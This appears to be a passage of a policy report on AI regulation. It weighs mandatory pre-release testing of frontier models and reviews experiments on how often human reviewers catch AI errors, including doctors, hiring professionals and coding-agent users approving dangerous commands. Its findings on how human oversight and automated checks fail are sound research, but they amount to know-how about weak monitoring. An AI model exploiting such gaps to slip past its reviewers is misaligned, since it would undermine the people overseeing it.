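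Opponents of mandatory testing object first to the delay. The Next Web's *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* notes that every week of the restricted preview gave rivals time to court OpenAI's customers. If a company replaces its best model every three months, a 30-day US review followed by a 30-day British one would take up two-thirds of that time. The delay would halve if the institutes tested simultaneously, but the White House's request makes that harder. OpenAI accepted the GPT-5.6 arrangement as a short-term step and opposed making it the "long-term default" (Fortune (2026)).

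Another objection, specific to the United Kingdom, is that most leading developers are American or Chinese, and the committee itself describes them as outside the UK's jurisdiction. If Parliament made testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, a company could launch elsewhere first, and British businesses would have to wait. AISI might even get early access to fewer models, because companies that now cooperate voluntarily might do only what the law required. Compulsory testing would also do little about open-weight models, which anyone can download once a foreign developer has published them.

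The objection about delay is strongest against a review with no deadline. A law could let a release go ahead after 30 days unless the regulator gave written reasons for blocking it. Such a rule would have given OpenAI and Anthropic more certainty than they had in June. The objection about foreign models is harder to answer, because a British law can't stop a Chinese company from publishing a model in China. That limits what compulsory testing could achieve, but it doesn't justify leaving access to the most widely sold American models voluntary. The risk of losing early access is real, but it would be smaller if the UK and the United States agreed to accept each other's tests.

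### What California, New York and Illinois require instead

Some US states require AI developers to disclose information but do not require the government to test or approve models. California passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in 2025. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement the act, describes a system in which developers design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it. State bodies receive reports of serious incidents and can check the companies' claims. New York and Illinois have followed with similar frameworks.

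The reasoning behind SB 53 is that legislators don't yet know enough to write good tests. Acting too early may lock in ineffective rules, but people may get hurt while legislators wait. Disclosure produces evidence for better rules later. It also delays companies less than a 30-day review would, since a developer can write its report while it finishes the model.

California's approach is weak at checking what companies report. Ziosi and colleagues accept that the state still has to become better at evaluating models and make sure it learns enough about serious incidents. Until it does, it will mostly be reading companies' accounts of their own tests, as the EU's AI Office does with model reports. CAISI has the testing experience that the states lack, but it isn't required to share its results with them.

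## Experiments on whether human reviewers catch AI errors

Testing before release leaves some faults, and many laws rely on a person to catch them while the system is in use. Researchers, mostly studying doctors, have tested whether people can do this. On average, people do better with AI advice than without it, but they are much worse at noticing when the advice is wrong.

### Green's case against oversight rules

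Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and manuals from around the world. Some restrict decisions made without human involvement, some let officials depart from the algorithm's advice, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. Green argues that people can't reliably provide any of these protections. London police using live facial recognition, for example, judged matches to be correct at three times the actual rate. Judges in several US jurisdictions tend to make the opposite error, frequently overruling an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant. They also often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

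Green also objects that oversight rules make flawed systems seem acceptable. An agency can answer criticism of its software by pointing to the official who makes the final decision, and when something goes wrong, that official takes the blame instead of the people who chose the software. Green argues that if an algorithm needs frequent overrides to be safe, the agency should improve it or stop using it.

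Green proposes that before using an algorithm, an agency should have to justify it in writing, with evidence that the planned human oversight of its decisions works, and get approval through a public review.

Gaube and colleagues agree that oversight can easily fail but treat this as a design problem. In their framework, success depends on reviewers' skills and motivation, warnings and a usable interface, and enough time and clear responsibilities. They describe three increasingly demanding goals: taking over when a system fails, detecting its errors, and performing better together than either the person or the AI would alone. A rule that achieves only the first goal could still be worth having.

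Human reviewers do sometimes catch errors. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an opinion piece by researchers in The Parliament Magazine, mentions British child welfare experts who corrected wrong algorithmic advice, and Green cites a similar finding from Allegheny County in Pennsylvania. Green and the researchers disagree less in practice than it seems, because both want evidence that a particular form of oversight works.

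### When review adds more errors than it removes

Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 decisions and gets 20 wrong. A reviewer checks all 1,000, catches half of the errors and overturns 5% of the 980 correct decisions.

- errors the reviewer misses: 20 × 0.5 = 10
- correct decisions the reviewer overturns: 980 × 0.05 = 49

The total rises from 20 errors to 59, even though the reviewer is right about 95% of the correct decisions. Review reduces the number of errors only if

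override rate < catch rate × p / (1 − p),

where p is the AI's error rate and the override rate is the share of correct decisions that the reviewer overturns. With p at 2% and a catch rate of 50%, the reviewer can overturn at most about 1% of the correct decisions. The table shows this limit for other cases.

| AI's error rate | Limit if the reviewer catches 20% of errors | Limit at 50% | Limit at 90% |
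|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.4% | 1.0% | 1.8% |
| 10% | 2.2% | 5.6% | 10% |
| 30% | 8.6% | 21% | 39% |

As the AI improves, reviewers have fewer errors to catch and more correct decisions they could wrongly overturn. A reviewer who used to improve the results may therefore start to introduce more errors than they catch, even if their own judgment has not become worse.

The formula treats all errors as equally bad. In the example, the reviewer prevents 10 errors and causes 49, so the review is still worthwhile if each prevented error would have done more than 4.9 times as much harm as each new one. That is plausible when the prevented error is a missed brain bleed and the new one is an unnecessary second scan. It is less plausible for benefits claims, where wrongly overturning an approval can leave somebody without money for rent.

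Human reviewers can reject correct AI suggestions so often that they make more errors than the AI alone. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of Barrett's oesophagus (a condition that can lead to cancer), examiners disregarded correct AI suggestions and made a wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases. If that is a share of all diagnoses, like the study's other figures, the AI alone was wrong about 15% of the time and the examiners using it about 26% of the time. On that reading, the examiners avoided about 36% of the AI's errors but rejected 19% of its correct suggestions. The limit, above which they would make more errors than the AI alone, was about 6%.

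Clinicians did somewhat better in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*. They first diagnosed an image alone, then saw the AI's answer. With its help, they corrected 384 errors but changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones. They rejected the AI's recommendation 104 times, and their final diagnosis was right in only 33 of those cases. This suggests that although the AI helped clinicians correct their own errors, they were probably poor at catching its mistakes.

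### The 2024 meta-analysis and what followed

The same pattern appears across many tasks. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments and measured differences in Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores.

| Comparison | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| Person with AI, against the person alone | +0.64 |
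| Person with AI, against whichever was better alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where the person was better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than the person | −0.54 |

One study in the sample illustrates the last two rows. When people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with an AI, but the AI alone was right 73% of the time. When they identified birds, people were right 81% of the time alone, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves.

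These experiments date from January 2020 to June 2023, so they are weak evidence of how good current systems are. The result about relative skill still matters because human involvement made results worse on tasks where AI outperformed people, and AI now outperforms people at many more tasks. Newer medical trials partly fit this pattern. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 did not diagnose significantly better than doctors with conventional resources. In a 2026 trial, AI help improved diagnosis, but doctors using the AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

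A law on oversight doesn't necessarily need a person working with an AI to outperform both the person alone and the AI alone. If a society wants doctors to make the final decision for reasons other than reducing errors, the relevant comparison may be with doctors working alone, and the average result is good by that comparison. But a regulator who requires human review to reduce an AI's errors has to compare the result with the AI alone.

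### Professionals who received discriminatory advice

The AI Act expects human oversight to help stop AI from discriminating, and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether it does. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany.

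The "applicants" were 528 other people, who had added up numbers for five minutes and played a game that measured whether they repaid money lent to them. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The professionals' pay depended on how a chosen applicant had performed. One group decided without AI. Another got recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third got them from a "generic" AI that favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told the third group that relying on this AI could lead them to discriminate.

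The professionals followed both AIs equally often. Those who decided alone slightly favoured women, while those with the generic AI discriminated against women and Italians. The fair AI removed the gender gap but not the preference for Germans.

Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, so blind trust doesn't explain the AI's influence. Gaudeul and colleagues call this reluctance to take a machine's advice "algorithm aversion". The AI nudged people's choices in a discriminatory direction even though they ignored much of its advice, so a low rate of agreement isn't evidence that reviewers are correcting bias.

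Most participants would have earned more money by following either AI than they did by making their own choices, so the experiment didn't reward them for resisting discrimination, which is arguably realistic. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, interviewees saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

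In a University of Washington experiment, participants picked three of five candidates to interview, with simulated AI advice that was neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. HRD's headline, *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, suggests that the participants' choices reflected the bias in the advice.

### Doctors who received wrong advice

Trials with deliberately wrong advice measure error detection more directly. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in which researchers in Pakistan randomly assigned 44 physicians to two groups in the summer of 2025. Both groups diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. The researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations for one group and left the other group's unaltered. The group with errors scored 73.3%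 for diagnostic reasoning and the other group 84.9%, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice may have been larger.

Other studies show similar harm with different kinds of AI. In a randomised study of 457 clinicians, cited in *From model failure to system harm*, systematically biased AI advice reduced diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 points. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a much larger drop in a study of 27 radiologists, who rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. They saw suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

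| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these mammograms wrong. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of earlier studies, also found that experts were less likely to follow wrong advice. But experts may also reject good advice. In the endoscopy study, they were more likely than non-experts to abandon a correct diagnosis that the AI agreed with.

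Wrong AI advice doesn't always do much damage. In the randomised trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists adopted an AI error to the patient's detriment in only 0.2% of observations. This shows that the tool was safe to use in that trial. It doesn't show that the pathologists were good at spotting its errors, because the AI was right in many of the observations counted.

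### An AI that gradually failed

A reviewer may also have to notice when a system that used to work has broken down. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested this with 30 practising physicians and 18 final-year medical students, who used an AI to classify 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The participants had been told that the AI was 96% accurate, but its accuracy fell from 90% in the first ten recordings to 60%, then 50%, and finally 0%.

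In the first block, participants were right 81% of the time, which was worse than the AI they were supposed to correct. In the last block, where the AI was always wrong, they were right 58% of the time. They resisted many of its errors but still did worse than people who judged the same recordings without its help. Anyone who noticed that the AI was always wrong could have scored 100% by choosing the opposite of its answer.

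Only six of the 48 participants reported afterwards that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed. This matters because Article 14 of the AI Act expects overseers to notice anomalies. A hospital that tracked the AI's error rate across all patients would probably have noticed the decline sooner, and Schlicker and colleagues suggest giving hospitals and developers more of the responsibility for detecting such changes.

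### How often people approve a coding agent's actions

Coding agents ask for human approval far more often than diagnostic tools do. A developer may see dozens or hundreds of requests a day to run a command or change a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans it proposes, which suggests that they pay more attention when there is something substantial to judge. They also start a quarter of interactive sessions with permission checks switched off.

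Reviewers who approve 97% of commands aren't necessarily careless, and neither are reviewers who rarely override an AI. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands.

Anthropic commissioned an experiment in which researchers replaced one permission request partway through a coding session with a clearly dangerous command. Of 1,053 paid testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check, which reviews commands in place of the user, blocked 89% of the same commands.

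This is strong evidence that routine approval is a weak safeguard, but the comparison probably overstates the automated check's advantage. Anthropic ran the study while preparing to make that check the default, and the testers worked in a test environment where mistakes had no consequences for them. A developer whose own database was at risk might read more carefully. The post also doesn't report how often the automated check blocks harmless commands, so the error formula can't be applied to it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

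### Which remedies improve detection

| Remedy | Did it improve detection? |
|---|---|
| Judging before seeing the AI's answer | No, in the trial with the failing AI |
| Training | 20 hours didn't prevent the harm; there was no untrained group to compare |
| Explanations | Generally not by themselves |
| Feedback on whether decisions were right | Mixed evidence |
| Warnings about particular cases | Probably, in one trial |
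| Workload limits | Apparently untested, though detection fell as requests accumulated |
| Planted errors | Useful for measuring detection; apparently untested as a way to improve it |
| A second human reviewer | Apparently untested |

Asking reviewers to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's should make them harder to sway, but it didn't help in an experiment by Schlicker and colleagues. The half of participants randomly assigned to judge first were right 52% of the time in the last block, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Their unaided judgements stayed about as accurate throughout, but their confidence in those judgements fell faster than their trust in the AI. They seem to have blamed themselves for the disagreements. Judging first still makes it possible to measure the AI's influence, because it records what the person would have decided alone. It may also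 help doctors keep their skills.

All 44 physicians in the Pakistani trial had completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. This training may have reduced the harm from AI errors, but it didn't eliminate it. Green also cites older research in which automation bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to check the machine. These findings count against rules that rely on awareness, such as the AI Act's requirement on automation bias.

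**Explanations.** Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no significant difference on average, and image-based explanations didn't protect the 457 clinicians from biased advice. Citations can make wrong advice more convincing. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions alone, then showed them an AI's answer with its sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as physicians corrected 110 errors but changed 23 correct answers to wrong ones.

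Most of the losses came in cases where the physician thought a source supported the AI's wrong answer. Physicians who had started with the right answer kept it in 23 of 25 cases when no source seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 when one did. The groups were small, and the researchers didn't randomly assign the citations, so the questions in the second group may have been harder. Still, a law that requires an AI to show its sources could help reviewers in most cases but mislead them in those where review is most needed.

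Reviewers rarely learn whether they were right to overrule a machine. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-analysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only 10 included conditions with such feedback. When people received explanations but no feedback, the person and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). With feedback, the estimate was positive (g = 0.30), though the uncertainty range included zero. No study had compared the same task with and without feedback, so other differences between the studies could explain the gap.

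*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two experiments in which physicians treated fictitious patients whom an AI had wrongly sorted into groups with high and low sensitivity to a medicine. The physicians saw the result of each treatment, but struggled to learn from these results that the groups were the same. Feedback may work better when it plainly states that the AI was wrong than when people have to infer this from a series of outcomes. In lending or hiring, even inferring errors from outcomes is difficult, because an employer, for example, never finds out how a rejected applicant would have performed.

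**Warnings and selective review.** *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports the most promising result, from a trial with 72 physicians trained in using AI. As in the earlier trial, half of the six cases came with wrong advice from ChatGPT. One group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings by three other AI models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other, with an uncertainty range of 1.4 to 13.9 points. The trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the benchmark figure. The light would also stay green when all the models make the same mistake.

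A similar signal could determine which cases a person reviews at all. Suppose it flags 100 of the 1,000 decisions in the earlier example, including 15 of the 20 errors. The same reviewer would catch 7.5 of the 15 and wrongly overturn 5% of the other 85, or about 4. Errors would fall from 20 to about 17, and the reviewer would check only a tenth of the cases. If the signal were no better than chance, the 100 cases would include about two errors, and the total would rise to about 24. Because the benefit depends on how well the signal finds errors, a regulator should ask to see how many known errors it flags.

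**Limits on workload.** The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's study suggests reviewers should see fewer requests. But people who got through more than 50 requests may have been working faster from the start, and nobody seems to have tested whether a cap or a break restores reviewers' attention. Asking for approval only when an action could do serious harm would reduce the workload without an arbitrary cap.

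In most of these trials, researchers plant errors to measure how many the reviewers catch. No trial seems to have tested whether planting errors regularly in real work keeps reviewers alert. An employer that plants errors to measure its staff's catch rate should also count how many correct AI decisions the staff overturn.

**A second reviewer.** The EU requires two people to confirm some biometric matches, but there doesn't seem to be a trial of a second human reviewer checking AI output. In a simple calculation, the voting rule matters at least as much as the number of reviewers. If two reviewers each catch 50% of errors and wrongly overturn 5% of correct decisions, and their mistakes are independent, then letting either one overturn a decision catches 75% of errors and wrongly overturns about 10% of correct decisions. Requiring both to agree catches only 25% of errors but wrongly overturns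 just 0.25% of correct decisions.

| Rule for overturning the AI | Errors missed | Correct decisions overturned | Total errors per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either reviewer can overturn | 5 | 96 | 101 |
| Both reviewers must agree | 15 | 2 | 17 |

Requiring both reviewers to agree is much better here because it prevents nearly all wrongful overrides. As with biometric matches, the benefit shrinks if the two reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. Where a missed error could kill someone, though, letting either reviewer object may be worth the many false alarms.

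### How far the results apply to legally required review

The AI in these experiments was wrong unusually often. Half of the cases in the two ChatGPT trials contained errors, and the AI was wrong on 12 of the last 40 mammograms. Errors are usually rarer in practice, so reviewers have less reason to be suspicious and may catch a smaller share. Fatigue and time pressure would reduce that share further.

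On the other hand, most participants had fewer ways to check a case than they would have in their jobs. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised evidence comes from written cases or structured tasks. A doctor in a clinic can examine the patient again, order another test or ask a colleague. Reviewers who are legally responsible for a decision may also be more careful than volunteers, though Green's examples of police and judges show that authority doesn't guarantee good judgement.

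Most of the experiments also involve people who make decisions with an AI's advice, which resembles decision sign-off. They are less informative about supervisors who watch an automatic system and occasionally step in, as Article 14 envisages. Schlicker and colleagues come closest to testing that kind of supervision. Their results are discouraging, but they used a single task in which the AI's accuracy fell rapidly and extremely far.

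Appeals are different because the person affected can supply new facts. A loan applicant can point out that the software counted somebody else's debt, an error that wouldn't be apparent from the file that the AI and the reviewer both use. None of the trials gave reviewers such information, so their low catch rates don't show that appeals are useless. Green objects to relying on appeals because the person has already suffered the decision by the time they can appeal, and many people don't know that they can appeal or have no means to do so.
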